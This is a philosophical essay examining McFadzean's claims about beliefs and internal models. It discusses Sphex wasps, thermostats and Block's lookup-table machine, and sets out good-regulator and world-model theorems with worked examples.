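These rows do not produce the loop, because the nest counts as inspected after one inspection. A wasp that followed these rows would pull the cricket in even if someone had moved it. To produce the loop, the table needs a rule that marks the nest as uninspected again whenever the wasp drags the cricket to the entrance.

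Intentional descriptions of the wasp differ in the same way. She should pull the cricket straight in if she remembers her inspection and trusts it, but look again if she thinks a parasite may have entered while she was fetching the cricket. Her repeated inspections would refute only the claim that she trusts the earlier one, though people usually tell the story to show that the wasp has no thoughts at all.

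The story is also mostly wrong, as *The Sphex story* (Keijzer 2013) shows by going back to the experiments. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported forty repetitions by one wasp, but he also found a colony of the same species in which wasps pulled the cricket in after a few trials. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a test of 31 wasps in which she moved the prey to as many as 15 different places, 2 to 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times. Ten broke out of the loop, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. A table with the resetting rule is therefore wrong about 45 per cent of the 22 wasps that either completed the procedure or broke the loop.

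Even "inspection" may be the wrong functional description. Keijzer reports that Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, found that some of them go inside to turn round, which they must do before they can drag the prey in. Calling the trip an inspection already assumes a purpose for it. The wasp is therefore a poor example of a system whose functional description is simply true while its intentional description is a matter of interpretation.

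### The immune system and the lookup-table machine

McFadzean's other biological case in *Models, Beliefs, and Agents* is the immune system, which he says models pathogens without believing anything. The body produces cells with many different receptors, and when a receptor fits part of a virus, the cell carrying that receptor multiplies. Some of its descendants survive for years, so the body responds faster to a second infection. This is a functional description. An observer could add that the immune system believes the virus has returned, and that a vaccine works by giving it a false belief.

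That ascription predicts the right response, but it predicts nothing that the description of the receptors doesn't. It also misleads anyone who takes it much further. Someone who mistakes the cat for a burglar will calm down on discovering the mistake, because beliefs combine with other information, but a hay fever sufferer can know that pollen is harmless and go on sneezing. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) recommended describing machines in mental terms when no other way of saying the same thing is as convenient. By that standard, there is little reason to ascribe beliefs to the immune system, even if a carefully limited ascription would be correct.

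Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that presents the opposite problem, because ascribing beliefs to it works extremely well. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions make sense. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth. Nobody could build this machine, because even if a person had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, it would need 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ paths, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

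Block supposed that the programmers might write the answers his Aunt Bertha would give. An observer could then use the same method to predict the machine's answers about as well as Aunt Bertha's. But Block concluded that the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer had thought of every clever answer in advance. He answered the objection that he was only giving "intelligent" a new meaning with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned how Jones did it would stop treating the games as evidence of his brilliance. Block's view excludes only some ways of producing the right answers, since he was happy to call Martians intelligent even if their internal processes were quite different from those of humans.

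If Block is right, a functional description can show that an intentional one is false even though the two always predict the same behaviour. This is a problem for Dennett's claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer. A defender of Dennett could reply that the predictions do eventually differ. A table for an hour's conversation has no entry for the sixty-first minute, when an observer who had ascribed a mind to the machine would expect another sensible reply. But Block noted that the programmers could make a table for a test of any length, and nobody would ever see a table that covered a whole lifetime fail.

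A conditionalist can say that "this machine is intelligent" is true given a background model in which intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly, and false given one in which how the machine produces its answers also matters. Both models are intentional, so the disagreement isn't between a functional and an intentional description. Block would add that only one of them captures what people mean by "intelligent", and a conditionalist needs to do more than list both models to answer him.

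### The Martian's prediction

Dennett's Martians predict human movements from physics alone, using a complete description that leaves no behaviour for beliefs to explain. Dennett borrowed them from the philosopher Robert Nozick and had one compete with an Earthling to predict what would follow a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen, repeats the caller's news that he is bringing the boss home within the hour, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying wine. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away.

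The two predictions are consistent, but the Earthling's is less detailed. The Earthling would still be right if the car took another route or the wine came from another shop. But if the driver braked too late, only the Martian would predict the collision.

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. This could suggest that people have beliefs from one another's point of view but not from the Martians'. Ten years later he said he wanted to discourage that reading. He also noticed a flaw in his story, which was that the Martian couldn't bet with the Earthling without treating the Earthling as having beliefs.

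### A thermostat beside an open window

Like the lit match under the thermostat, these cases suggest a limit on compatibility. Let F(s) be the set of behaviours that a functional description allows in situation s, and N(s) the set that an intentional description allows. Both descriptions can be correct only if what actually happens belongs to both sets. So if

F(s) ∩ N(s) = ∅

for some situation that can arise, at least one of the descriptions is wrong. In the story of Mrs Gardner, the Martian's set contains one exact course of events and the Earthling's contains a great many, including that one. If the sets have no member in common, an observer can tell in advance that there is a mistake somewhere, but has to watch the system to find out where.

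Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C and hangs it beside an open window. Most of the room is at 22°C, but the air around the thermostat's metal strip is at 15°C. The switch closes whenever the strip is below 20°C, so an engineer predicts that the heating will be on. An observer who takes the intentional stance can interpret the thermostat in several ways.

| Ascribed belief | Ascribed desire | Predicted heating |
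|---|---|---|
| The room is at 22°C | The room should be at 20°C | Off |
| The room is at 15°C | The room should be at 20°C | On |
| The air by the strip is at 15°C | The air by the strip should be at 20°C | On |

The heating is on, so the observer who ascribed a true belief about the room was wrong. That observer had reasonably followed the principle of charity, which recommends ascribing true beliefs where possible. The other two ascriptions agree with the engineer, although only one of them ascribes a false belief to the thermostat.

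An observer could avoid being wrong by waiting to see what the heating did and then attributing a matching belief to the thermostat. The intentional description would then be compatible with any functional description, but it would predict nothing. To be worth testing, it needs a rule fixed in advance, such as that the thermostat believes the whole room is as warm as the air around it.

McCarthy read in the instructions for an electric blanket that if the user put the control on a window sill in a cold draught, it would "think" the entire room was cold and make the bed too hot. He argued that the manufacturer could have left out the quotation marks, because the control had three possible beliefs (that the room was too hot, too cold or all right) and the warning helped people decide where to put it. He admitted that nobody would bother with the concept of belief if thermostats were the only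 things to think about, just as nobody would bother with the concept of number if there were only zero and one.

Sometimes both descriptions are wrong. In a 1979 story that McKee quotes, McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs because a valve was stuck and hot water kept flowing after the controller had tried to stop it. The upstairs thermostat did not wrongly believe that it was cold there, and the furnace thermostat did not wrongly believe that the water was too cold. Someone who knew only what the controller was designed to do, or only what it believed and wanted, would have expected the house to cool down, so explaining the heat required the physical stance.

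### Whether belief does any work

Even if two descriptions agree about behaviour, the functional one may seem to identify the real causes and leave belief with no causal role. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument, which he set out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and elsewhere.

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is sufficient for it.
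2. A belief depends on physical states but is not identical to any of them.
3. An event with one sufficient cause does not have another, except in unusual cases, such as when two assassins' bullets hit the victim at once.
4. Ordinary actions are not cases of this unusual kind.
5. Therefore beliefs do not cause actions.

Kim did not want to accept the conclusion, and thought it gave philosophers a reason to reject the second premise and identify beliefs with physical states. But the argument is a serious difficulty for anyone who keeps the two descriptions separate. If closing the switch is enough to turn the heating on, the belief that the room is cold seems to play no part in turning it on.

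A common reply is that a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect. In "Mental Causation", Stephen Yablo (1992) imagined a pigeon trained to peck at red things. It pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause. Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) defined the idea more exactly, saying that C makes a difference to E if E would occur when C did and would not occur when C did not.

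In an example from Dennett, a stockbroker orders 500 shares. If her fingers had not moved in exactly the way they did, they would have moved slightly differently and she would still have placed the order. If she had not wanted the shares, she would not have placed it. Because the order depends on her desire rather than on the exact movement, List and Menzies conclude that a higher-level cause can exclude a lower-level one. Dennett made a similar claim in 1981, writing that at some points what people do depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and not on any of the countless other ways in which they differ.

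The reply works best where many different mechanisms or circumstances lead to one action. *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (McCarthy, 1983) describes a computer that beeps when it "wants more paper". The computer might beep because the printer is out of paper, but it might also beep early because a lot of printing is coming up or because the one operator who knows how to load the paper will soon leave, and it might be mistaken about how much paper is left. None of these conditions is present every time it beeps, so "wants more paper" picks out something they have in common and is not just a long-winded way of saying that the printer is out of paper.

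The exact curve of a thermostat's strip makes no difference, since a slightly different curve would also close the switch. The switch closes because the strip has bent far enough, and a functional description already includes that. If the thermostat's belief is the same state under another name, it causes whatever the bending causes, but a belief that was something more would have nothing left to cause.

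Kim could still object that making a difference is not the same as producing an effect, and that the physical states do all the producing. This objection matters only if causation requires more than difference-making, which philosophers still dispute.

McCarthy's 1979 paper gives an example in which a claim about what would have happened otherwise depends on a theory. Suppose that u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5, and that x, y and z are all 1. "If x were 2, u would be 5" is true in a theory that changes x and leaves y and z alone. Outside the theory, someone could argue that changing x would also change y, so u might not be 5. McCarthy suggested that statements about what a machine would have done with different intentions often get their meaning from an approximate theory in the same way. This favours McFadzean's dependence thesis, because the claim that a belief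 made the difference also needs a background model that specifies what else to hold fixed.

The difference-making reply is less helpful to his claim that beliefs exist only in models of agents, because destroying an observer's account of the stockbroker would not change her order.

### The denial that beliefs are in the mechanism

McFadzean's essays differ on this point. *Models, Beliefs, and Agents*, according to the notes on it, treats functional and intentional accounts as compatible descriptions at different levels. Earlier in November 2025, however, McFadzean had treated belief attribution as a useful fiction. He denied most bluntly that agents have beliefs in *The Nature of Beliefs* (29 October 2025): "Agents don't have beliefs; models of agents do."

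A fiction is false by some standard outside the story. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in the stories, but we call it fiction because it is false of London. Anyone who calls the thermostat's belief a fiction needs a similar standard. The functional background model cannot provide one, because it has no concept of belief. The intentional background model cannot either, because under that model the thermostat does believe that the room is cold.

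The denial must therefore come from a third background model, which includes both mechanisms and their observers and places beliefs with the observers. The denial is true given that model but false given Dennett's account, on which beliefs belong to the system whose behaviour has the pattern. McFadzean himself argues in *Conditionalism* that evaluating any claim presupposes interpretive conditions, so he can't present this denial as independent of interpretation.

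He could drop the word "fiction" and, like McCarthy, treat belief as a concept that belongs to an approximate theory and may seem to disappear when someone examines it too closely.

Or McFadzean could say that only what a physical description mentions is really in the mechanism. But a physical description of a thermostat mentions metal, heat and electric current, not readings, commands or a model of the room. By that standard the internal model is a fiction too, and he would lose his reason for saying that an agent must have an internal model but need not have beliefs.

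## Theorems on whether a controller must contain a model

McFadzean has another reason for treating internal models differently from beliefs. According to *Sequence 4*, he takes a 1970 theorem to prove that nothing can control a system reliably without containing a model of it. An agent would then contain an internal model whether or not anyone interpreted the agent, but would have beliefs only under an observer's interpretation. The theorem proves much less, and the later theorems that cover more regulators or yield richer models do not support drawing the line between models and beliefs where he does.

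### What Conant and Ashby proved

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone who builds a good regulator also builds a model, intentionally or not. They thought this would give neurology a theoretical basis, since a brain that regulates its owner's survival would have to model its environment.

In their set-up, an event occurs in the system, the regulator acts, and the event and the action together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

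H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

as small as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. For example, suppose that a room without heating would be at 12, 16 or 20°C, depending on the weather. A regulator that adds 8, 4 or 0 degrees respectively always produces 20°C, so the entropy is zero.

The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose a regulator sometimes gets different outcomes from the same event. For instance, it varies the heating in cold weather, so that the room is at 20°C with probability 0.8 and at 21°C with probability 0.2.
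2. Making the likelier outcome even likelier always lowers the entropy. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would reduce it from 0.72 to 0.47 bits.
3. So the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator gets a single outcome from each event, though several actions may produce that outcome.
4. For each event, keep one of those actions and discard the others. The outcomes stay the same, so the regulator is still optimal, and its action is now a function of the event:

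h : events → actions

This function h is the model. By "model", Conant and Ashby meant a structure-preserving map, such as the one that relates a table-top replica to Chartres cathedral, or one that pairs the inputs, states and outputs of two machines so that they run in parallel. They surveyed such maps and found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They remarked that it might seem possible to make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions, but they thought their case was still worth singling out.

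The title describes a result about every good regulator, but the fourth step shows only that some optimal regulator has the form of a function. Suppose the room has two identical heaters, and in cold weather the regulator tosses a coin to decide which to use. The room is always at 20°C, but the weather does not determine the action, so this regulator is not a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. They acknowledged such regulators and called them unnecessarily complex. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, doubts that description, because a regulator without randomness may be harder to build than one with some.

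The function can also contain no information. In Thobani's example, a golf green slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator is then a putter fixed at one angle, such as 63 degrees. That angle is a function of the hole's location, since a constant is a function of anything, but nobody could learn anything about the hole from it. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good regulation either, because a heater that always kept the room at 40°C would score perfectly by that measure. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post, John Wentworth suggests that the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen.

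In McFadzean's weakest sense, an internal model is structure that distinguishes situations needing different responses. He does not need a theorem to show that a successful regulator has a model in this sense, because if no single action would succeed in both of two situations, a regulator that succeeds in both must act differently in them. But he also thinks a model generates expectations about what will happen next. The theorem does not show that a regulator has a model of this richer kind, because the function h pairs each event with an action and contains nothing about the consequences.

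### Stricter definitions of a model

From the 1970s, control engineers developed more rigorous results, called the internal model principle. In the version Thobani examines, the controller's states match the states of the source of disturbance one to one, and once regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. The fixed putter would fail this test if the hole moved around. A bicycle's suspension spring passes it, at least on bumpy ground that gradually levels out, because the spring's length depends one to one on the height of the ground under the wheel. But nobody can run the spring by itself to predict the next bump, because all its information about the ground comes from the ground, moment by moment.

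Requiring the controller to be causally separate from the disturbance doesn't solve the problem. Thobani imagines waves that alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws a rock up the beach, a low one drags it down to the seabed, and later waves don't affect it. If something in the rock, such as its radiation, changes steadily like a clock, the rock's location and clock reading together determine the height of every later wave. An observer can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups, one for high waves and one for low. The rock then satisfies the formal conditions for containing a model of the sea, but the observer had to know about the waves to choose the groups.

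Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that someone or something can use. Whether a thing is a model then depends partly on its user, which can be the controller itself rather than an outside observer. McFadzean's asymmetry thesis needs an internal model of this kind, but the spring and the rock regulate well without one, so good regulation doesn't guarantee such a model.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, instead defines a model by shared information. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest description of the world's program, and M is the number of bits saved. Ruffini compares the world's output with the regulator on and off. Let Δ be the number of bits by which regulation reduces the length of the output's shortest description. If shorter programs are more probable to begin with, the probability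 of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the regulated output, is at most

C · 2^(M − Δ)

for some constant C. If M is ten bits less than Δ, the bound is 1,024 times lower than if they are equal. Good regulators that share little information with the world are thus improbable rather than impossible, and the result depends on the assumption about shorter programs. M is also symmetrical, apart from small corrections. By this definition a room contains as much of a model of its thermostat as the thermostat does of the room.

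### Beliefs derived from regulation

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. Under its definition, a system has a model if an observer can interpret the system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

The agent is a machine with a set X of internal states. Its output function r gives the action it takes in each state, and its update function u gives its next state from its present state and a sensor reading. The environment has a set Y of states and a function e that takes its present state and the agent's action, and gives its next state and the reading. If the agent is in state x and the environment in state y, one step runs as follows:

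- the agent takes the action a = r(x);
- the environment moves to y′ and produces the reading s, where (y′, s) = e(y, a);
- the agent moves to x′ = u(x, s).

The observer then chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs (x, y) that count as success. Because the pairs include the agent's own state, success can mean a warm room or an animal's steady body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R of pairs that

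- is not empty;
- is closed under the dynamics, meaning that a system in R is still in R after the next step;
- lies inside G.

So if the agent and its environment start in R, they remain in the good set for ever. From R the observer can read off a belief map ψ, which assigns to each internal state the set of environment states that the agent considers possible:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

It is reasonable to call these beliefs only if they change as beliefs should. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes action a and gets reading s. The environment must now be in one of the states in

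update(B, a, s) = {y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B}.

The belief map is consistent if, for every state x and every reading s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

In words, the agent's new beliefs must allow every possibility that its old beliefs, its action and the reading leave open. They may allow others too, because Virgo and colleagues let the agent forget.

Lemma 3.2 is that R is closed under the dynamics if and only if ψ is consistent. This follows from the definition of ψ. If R is closed, then whenever (x, y) is in R, so is the next pair (x′, y′). This means that if the agent considered y possible before the step, it considers y′ possible afterwards, which is what consistency requires. Conversely, if R is not closed, then some pair (x, y) in R is followed by a pair (x′, y′) outside R, and the agent's new beliefs wrongly rule out y′.

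Theorem 3.4 adds desires, represented by φ(x), the set of environment states y for which (x, y) is in G. These are the states the agent is content with when it is in x. The agent regulates successfully from its own point of view if ψ is consistent, ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x, and ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x, so that it always believes its goal is satisfied. The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, if and only if it regulates successfully from its own point of view with the ψ and φ that G and R define. In the proof, the lemma deals with closure. The other conditions match because R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty, and R lies inside G exactly when every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x).

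Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one does not require the regulator to be simple or the agent to see the whole environment. It does assume that time passes in steps and that nothing happens at random. Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend the theorem to random systems.

#### A thermostat with two states

Suppose a thermostat is either on or off, and a room can be at 18, 20, 22, 24 or 26°C. At each step, the room warms by 2 degrees if the heating is on and cools by 2 degrees if it is off, but it never goes above 26°C or below 18°C. The sensor then reads "warm" at 22°C or above and "cold" below that. The thermostat turns off after a warm reading and on after a cold one. The observer wants the room to stay between 19 and 25°C, so six of the ten combinations of thermostat state and room temperature are good.

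| Now | After one step |
|---|---|
| On, 20°C | Off, 22°C |
| Off, 22°C | On, 20°C |
| Off, 24°C | Off, 22°C |
| On, 22°C | Off, 24°C |
| Off, 20°C | On, 18°C (too cold) |
| On, 24°C | Off, 26°C (too hot) |

A regulating set cannot include either of the last two combinations. The first two form a cycle, which is the smallest regulating set. The observer can add the third combination, which leads into the cycle, and then the fourth, which leads to the third. So there are exactly three regulating sets, and each gives the thermostat different beliefs.

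| Regulating set | Belief about the room when on | Belief about the room when off |
|---|---|---|
| The cycle | It is at 20°C | It is at 22°C |
| The cycle and (off, 24°C) | It is at 20°C | It is at 22 or 24°C |
| All four combinations | It is at 20 or 22°C | It is at 22 or 24°C |

With the largest set, the observer ascribes to a thermostat that is off the belief that the room is at 22 or 24°C. Without heating, the room must cool to 20 or 22°C, so if the next reading is cold, the room can only be at 20°C. The thermostat turns on, and the observer ascribes to it the belief that the room is at 20 or 22°C. This belief is less precise than the evidence warrants, but the theorem allows it because the thermostat may forget information.

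Suppose the sun warms the room to 24°C while the heating is off. Under the first belief map, the thermostat falsely believes that the room is at 22°C, but under the other two its belief is true. The thermostat, the room and the good range are the same under all three maps.

The next reading does give the observer a reason to prefer the larger sets. The room cools to 22°C and the sensor reads "warm", which a thermostat that was sure the room had been at 22°C should have considered impossible. The interpretation based on the smallest regulating set is sound only while the system stays in the cycle, so an observer who expects sunshine should choose a larger set. If nothing disturbs the cycle, all three interpretations remain consistent with everything that happens.

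The choice of good set also matters. If the observer wants the room to stay between 21 and 25°C, the same thermostat has no regulating set, because the room always eventually cools to 20°C. The thermostat then isn't a good regulator, so the theorem gives no reason to ascribe any beliefs to it.

Virgo and colleagues also point out that the model does not have to match the real environment. An observer could interpret the thermostat's cycle using a model of a world with only one state, in which heating always leads to a warm reading and not heating always leads to a cold one. This model predicts every reading in the cycle, but under it the thermostat has no beliefs about temperature.

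#### Models that never change

A doorstop has one state and does nothing. If it keeps a door open, Theorem 3.4 still implies that an observer can interpret it as having a model, because the door and its surroundings stay within some regulating set R. In this interpretation, the doorstop's only belief is that the environment is in R. An environment in R stays in R, so the observer can consistently attribute the same belief to the doorstop forever.

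Virgo and colleagues accept this interpretation as valid but trivial, because the ascribed belief never depends on anything that happens to the doorstop. They contrast it with a detective investigating a crime. An observer would expect the beliefs ascribed to the detective to change with each discovery and to reflect what the detective really knows. Many simple robots that seem to manage without a model fall somewhere in between. Allowing trivial models protects the theorem from counterexamples, but it makes the bare statement that a regulator has a model nearly worthless. The important question is how far the ascribed beliefs depend on what happens to the regulator, and Virgo and colleagues have not yet found a way to measure that.

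### What remains of the asymmetry

Virgo and colleagues identify three choices an observer makes before ascribing a model: where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. In the thermostat example, these are the division between device and room, the range of 19 to 25°C, and the regulating set. They conclude that an observer imposes the model from outside, though they agree with Dennett that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. An observer cannot make the 21 to 25°C range work by choosing it, and the belief map follows once G and R are fixed.

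The observer even decides which side is the regulator, because the definitions treat agent and environment almost alike. With small changes to the mathematics, an observer could interpret the room as regulating the thermostat and as believing, whenever it is at 20°C, that the heating is on.

This supports McFadzean's dependence thesis, because "the thermostat believes the room is at 22°C" is true given one regulating set and false given another. But it counts against the asymmetry in *Models, Beliefs, and Agents*, which requires a kind of model that every agent contains independently of anyone's interpretation. Conant and Ashby's function is plausibly in the agent, but some good regulators lack it and in others it is constant. Virgo and colleagues' model is available for every good regulator, but it consists of ascribed beliefs, which McFadzean places with the observer.

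The theorem shows only that an interpretation of a certain kind always exists, which does not prove that models belong to observers. Fodor could accept every step and reply that ascribing a "belief" to a doorstop shows how little these ascriptions have to do with real beliefs, which depend on representations inside the agent. But he could say the same about the thermostat's internal model, so his reply does not justify the asymmetry either.

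McFadzean could more naturally reply that functional claims are conditional too. His general doctrine already implies this, and according to *Sequence 4* he also holds that whether a model is adequate depends on its purpose. So he only needed to say that claims about internal models and claims about beliefs have different conditions, not that internal models exist independently of any observer.

This point has some merit. The table of the thermostat's transitions depends on where the observer draws the boundary and which variables they record, but it is the same under all three regulating sets. The belief table depends on those choices and also on a good set and a regulating set. The functional description therefore depends on fewer conditions, so people with different aims can agree on it more easily.

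But the transition table only lists what the thermostat does after each reading. It doesn't model the room until someone adds the belief map, which says that being off represents a room at 22 or 24°C. So if "model" means more than "mechanism", the extra conditions apply to the internal model. McFadzean could say instead that an agent must be capable of bearing an internal model, whether or not anyone ascribes one. But by Theorem 3.4, every good regulator is equally capable of bearing beliefs. His defence preserves a difference of degree between functional and intentional descriptions, but gives up the claim that an agent must have a model and need not have beliefs.

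An observer could reduce the number of choices by always using the largest regulating set, which exists whenever any regulating set does, though it gives the vaguest beliefs. Virgo and colleagues also suggest studying every possible boundary and goal together, scoring the choices numerically, or counting as good only those states in which the system still exists. The last suggestion makes sense for an organism, but a thermostat still exists at 10°C, so this criterion doesn't explain why 19 to 25°C is the right range.

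### Agents that can pursue many goals

A thermostat has only one goal, so an observer can interpret it in many ways. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for agents that can pursue many different goals on request. They define a "world model" as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is much closer to the usual meaning of "model" than Conant and Ashby's function is, because someone could use it to simulate the environment.

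The environment has finitely many states and the agent observes all of them. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities do not change over time. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

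The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot lights an old boiler successfully with probability 0.7 on each attempt. Someone asks it to make ten attempts, aiming for either at most r successes or more than r, and to show its choice by its first action. The chance of at most 6 successes is about 0.35, and the chance of at most 7 is about 0.62. The best strategy is therefore to aim for more than r when r is 6 or less, and for at most r when r is 7 or more. An observer who sees the robot switch at 7, and knows that it chooses optimally, can infer that the probability of lighting the boiler is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

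If P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues show that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Increasing n to 10,001 lowers this bound to about 0.007. Therefore, even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it retains some competence at very long tasks.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

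This is better support for the claim that agents contain models, but it covers a much smaller class of agents than McFadzean had in mind. His class includes the immune system and creatures that follow a lookup table. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even rough limits on the transition probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that is competent only at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. They also say that their main theorem shows only that the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, encodes a model. The agent need not use the model for planning, so the theorem does not show that it meets Thobani's requirement.

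The extra assumptions reduce the observer's freedom. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the observer decides what the agent is trying to do, whereas here people give the agent a goal and can check its success against what happens in the environment. With one goal, three belief maps remained possible for the thermostat, but a series of either-or goals confines each transition probability to a narrow range. The observer still has to choose which states to use to describe the environment and know which request stands for which goal.

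The recovered model also describes how the environment really works, which may differ from how the agent takes it to work. Richens and colleagues explain that the same method would recover the agent's own model if the agent acted nearly optimally according to that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that agents must have one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and do not observe everything. For random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its side of an either-or goal can still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The paper also shows that, for the theorem to hold, a deterministic agent in a fully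 observed environment needs to be competent only at choices between two sequences of subgoals, a much smaller set of goals than the one in the original theorem.

The extension implies that an agent that is good enough at the goals must encode the transition probabilities even if every state of the environment looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals concern the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out. In the proof, the best strategy is to make one informed choice at the start and then move at random. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that saw every state as the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. So whether competence requires a model of the hidden states depends on whether the person setting the goals describes them in terms of those states or the agent's observations.

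## Theorems on how many goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour

The two-state thermostat had three possible sets of beliefs partly because the theorem on regulators lets an agent forget what it has learned. A stricter rule does not always leave the observer fewer choices. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) require each belief to be an exact probability distribution and each change of belief to follow Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. A machine as simple as a pair of counters satisfies their rule in infinitely many ways.

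### A machine that counts coin tosses

Under this definition, an interpretation consists of an interpretation map and a model. The map ψ assigns to each internal state y a probability distribution over hypotheses about the world, so that ψ(h | y) is how probable the machine considers hypothesis h when it is in state y. The model φ gives the probability φ(s | h) of each input s if h is true. Suppose that input s takes the machine from state y to state y′. The interpretation is consistent if

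ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / Σ ψ(k | y) φ(s | k),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses k. In words, the belief assigned to the next state must be the Bayesian update of the belief assigned to the present one. (A more general version covers worlds that change between inputs.)

A machine does nothing except count a coin's heads and tails. So far it has counted 3 heads and 1 tail. What probability does it assign to heads on the next toss?

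An observer can interpret the machine as estimating the coin's unknown bias, and as having started out as if it had already seen 1 head and 1 tail. It then expects heads with probability

(3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

Another observer might add 5 imaginary heads and 1 imaginary tail, which gives

(3 + 5) / (4 + 6) = 8/10 = 0.8.

Both interpretations update correctly. Let H and T be the numbers of heads and tails, including the imaginary ones. The machine's belief about the bias b is a curve proportional to

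b^(H − 1) (1 − b)^(T − 1).

When the coin lands heads, Bayes' theorem multiplies this curve by b. This raises H by one, just as the counter does. After one more head the two probabilities become 5/7 ≈ 0.71 and 9/11 ≈ 0.82. So "it expects heads with probability 0.67" is true of the original state under one interpretation and false under the other, and the machine records no imaginary tosses. An observer who adds 1 imaginary head and 395 imaginary tails gets a probability of 0.01.

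Virgo and colleagues also describe an interpretation on which the machine assumes the coin lands heads either 75 or 25 per cent of the time, and starts with even odds between the two. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75 per cent by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 3 heads and 1 tail the odds are 9 to 1, so the machine expects heads with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

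Further tosses remove some of these disagreements. After 600 heads and 400 tails, the interpretations that add 2 and 6 imaginary tosses give 0.600 and 0.601. But the interpretation with two possible biases gives 0.75, because the machine is now almost certain of the wrong bias. This interpretation is still consistent, because the definition doesn't refer to what really produces the inputs. Virgo and colleagues wanted to allow for reasoners whose beliefs are coherent but mistaken.

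The rule excludes learning in a machine where any state can follow any other, whatever the input. Every state that might come next must carry the same updated belief, so all states carry the same belief and it never changes. This holds however improbable the transitions are. If a fault makes the coin counter jump to a random pair of numbers once in a billion tosses, and any pair can come up, the counter has no consistent interpretation on which its beliefs change. An engineer can therefore ascribe beliefs about the coin to the device if the description leaves out such faults, but not if it includes them. This result arises partly because the rule requires exact updating, and Virgo and colleagues expect that similar rules exist for approximate updating.

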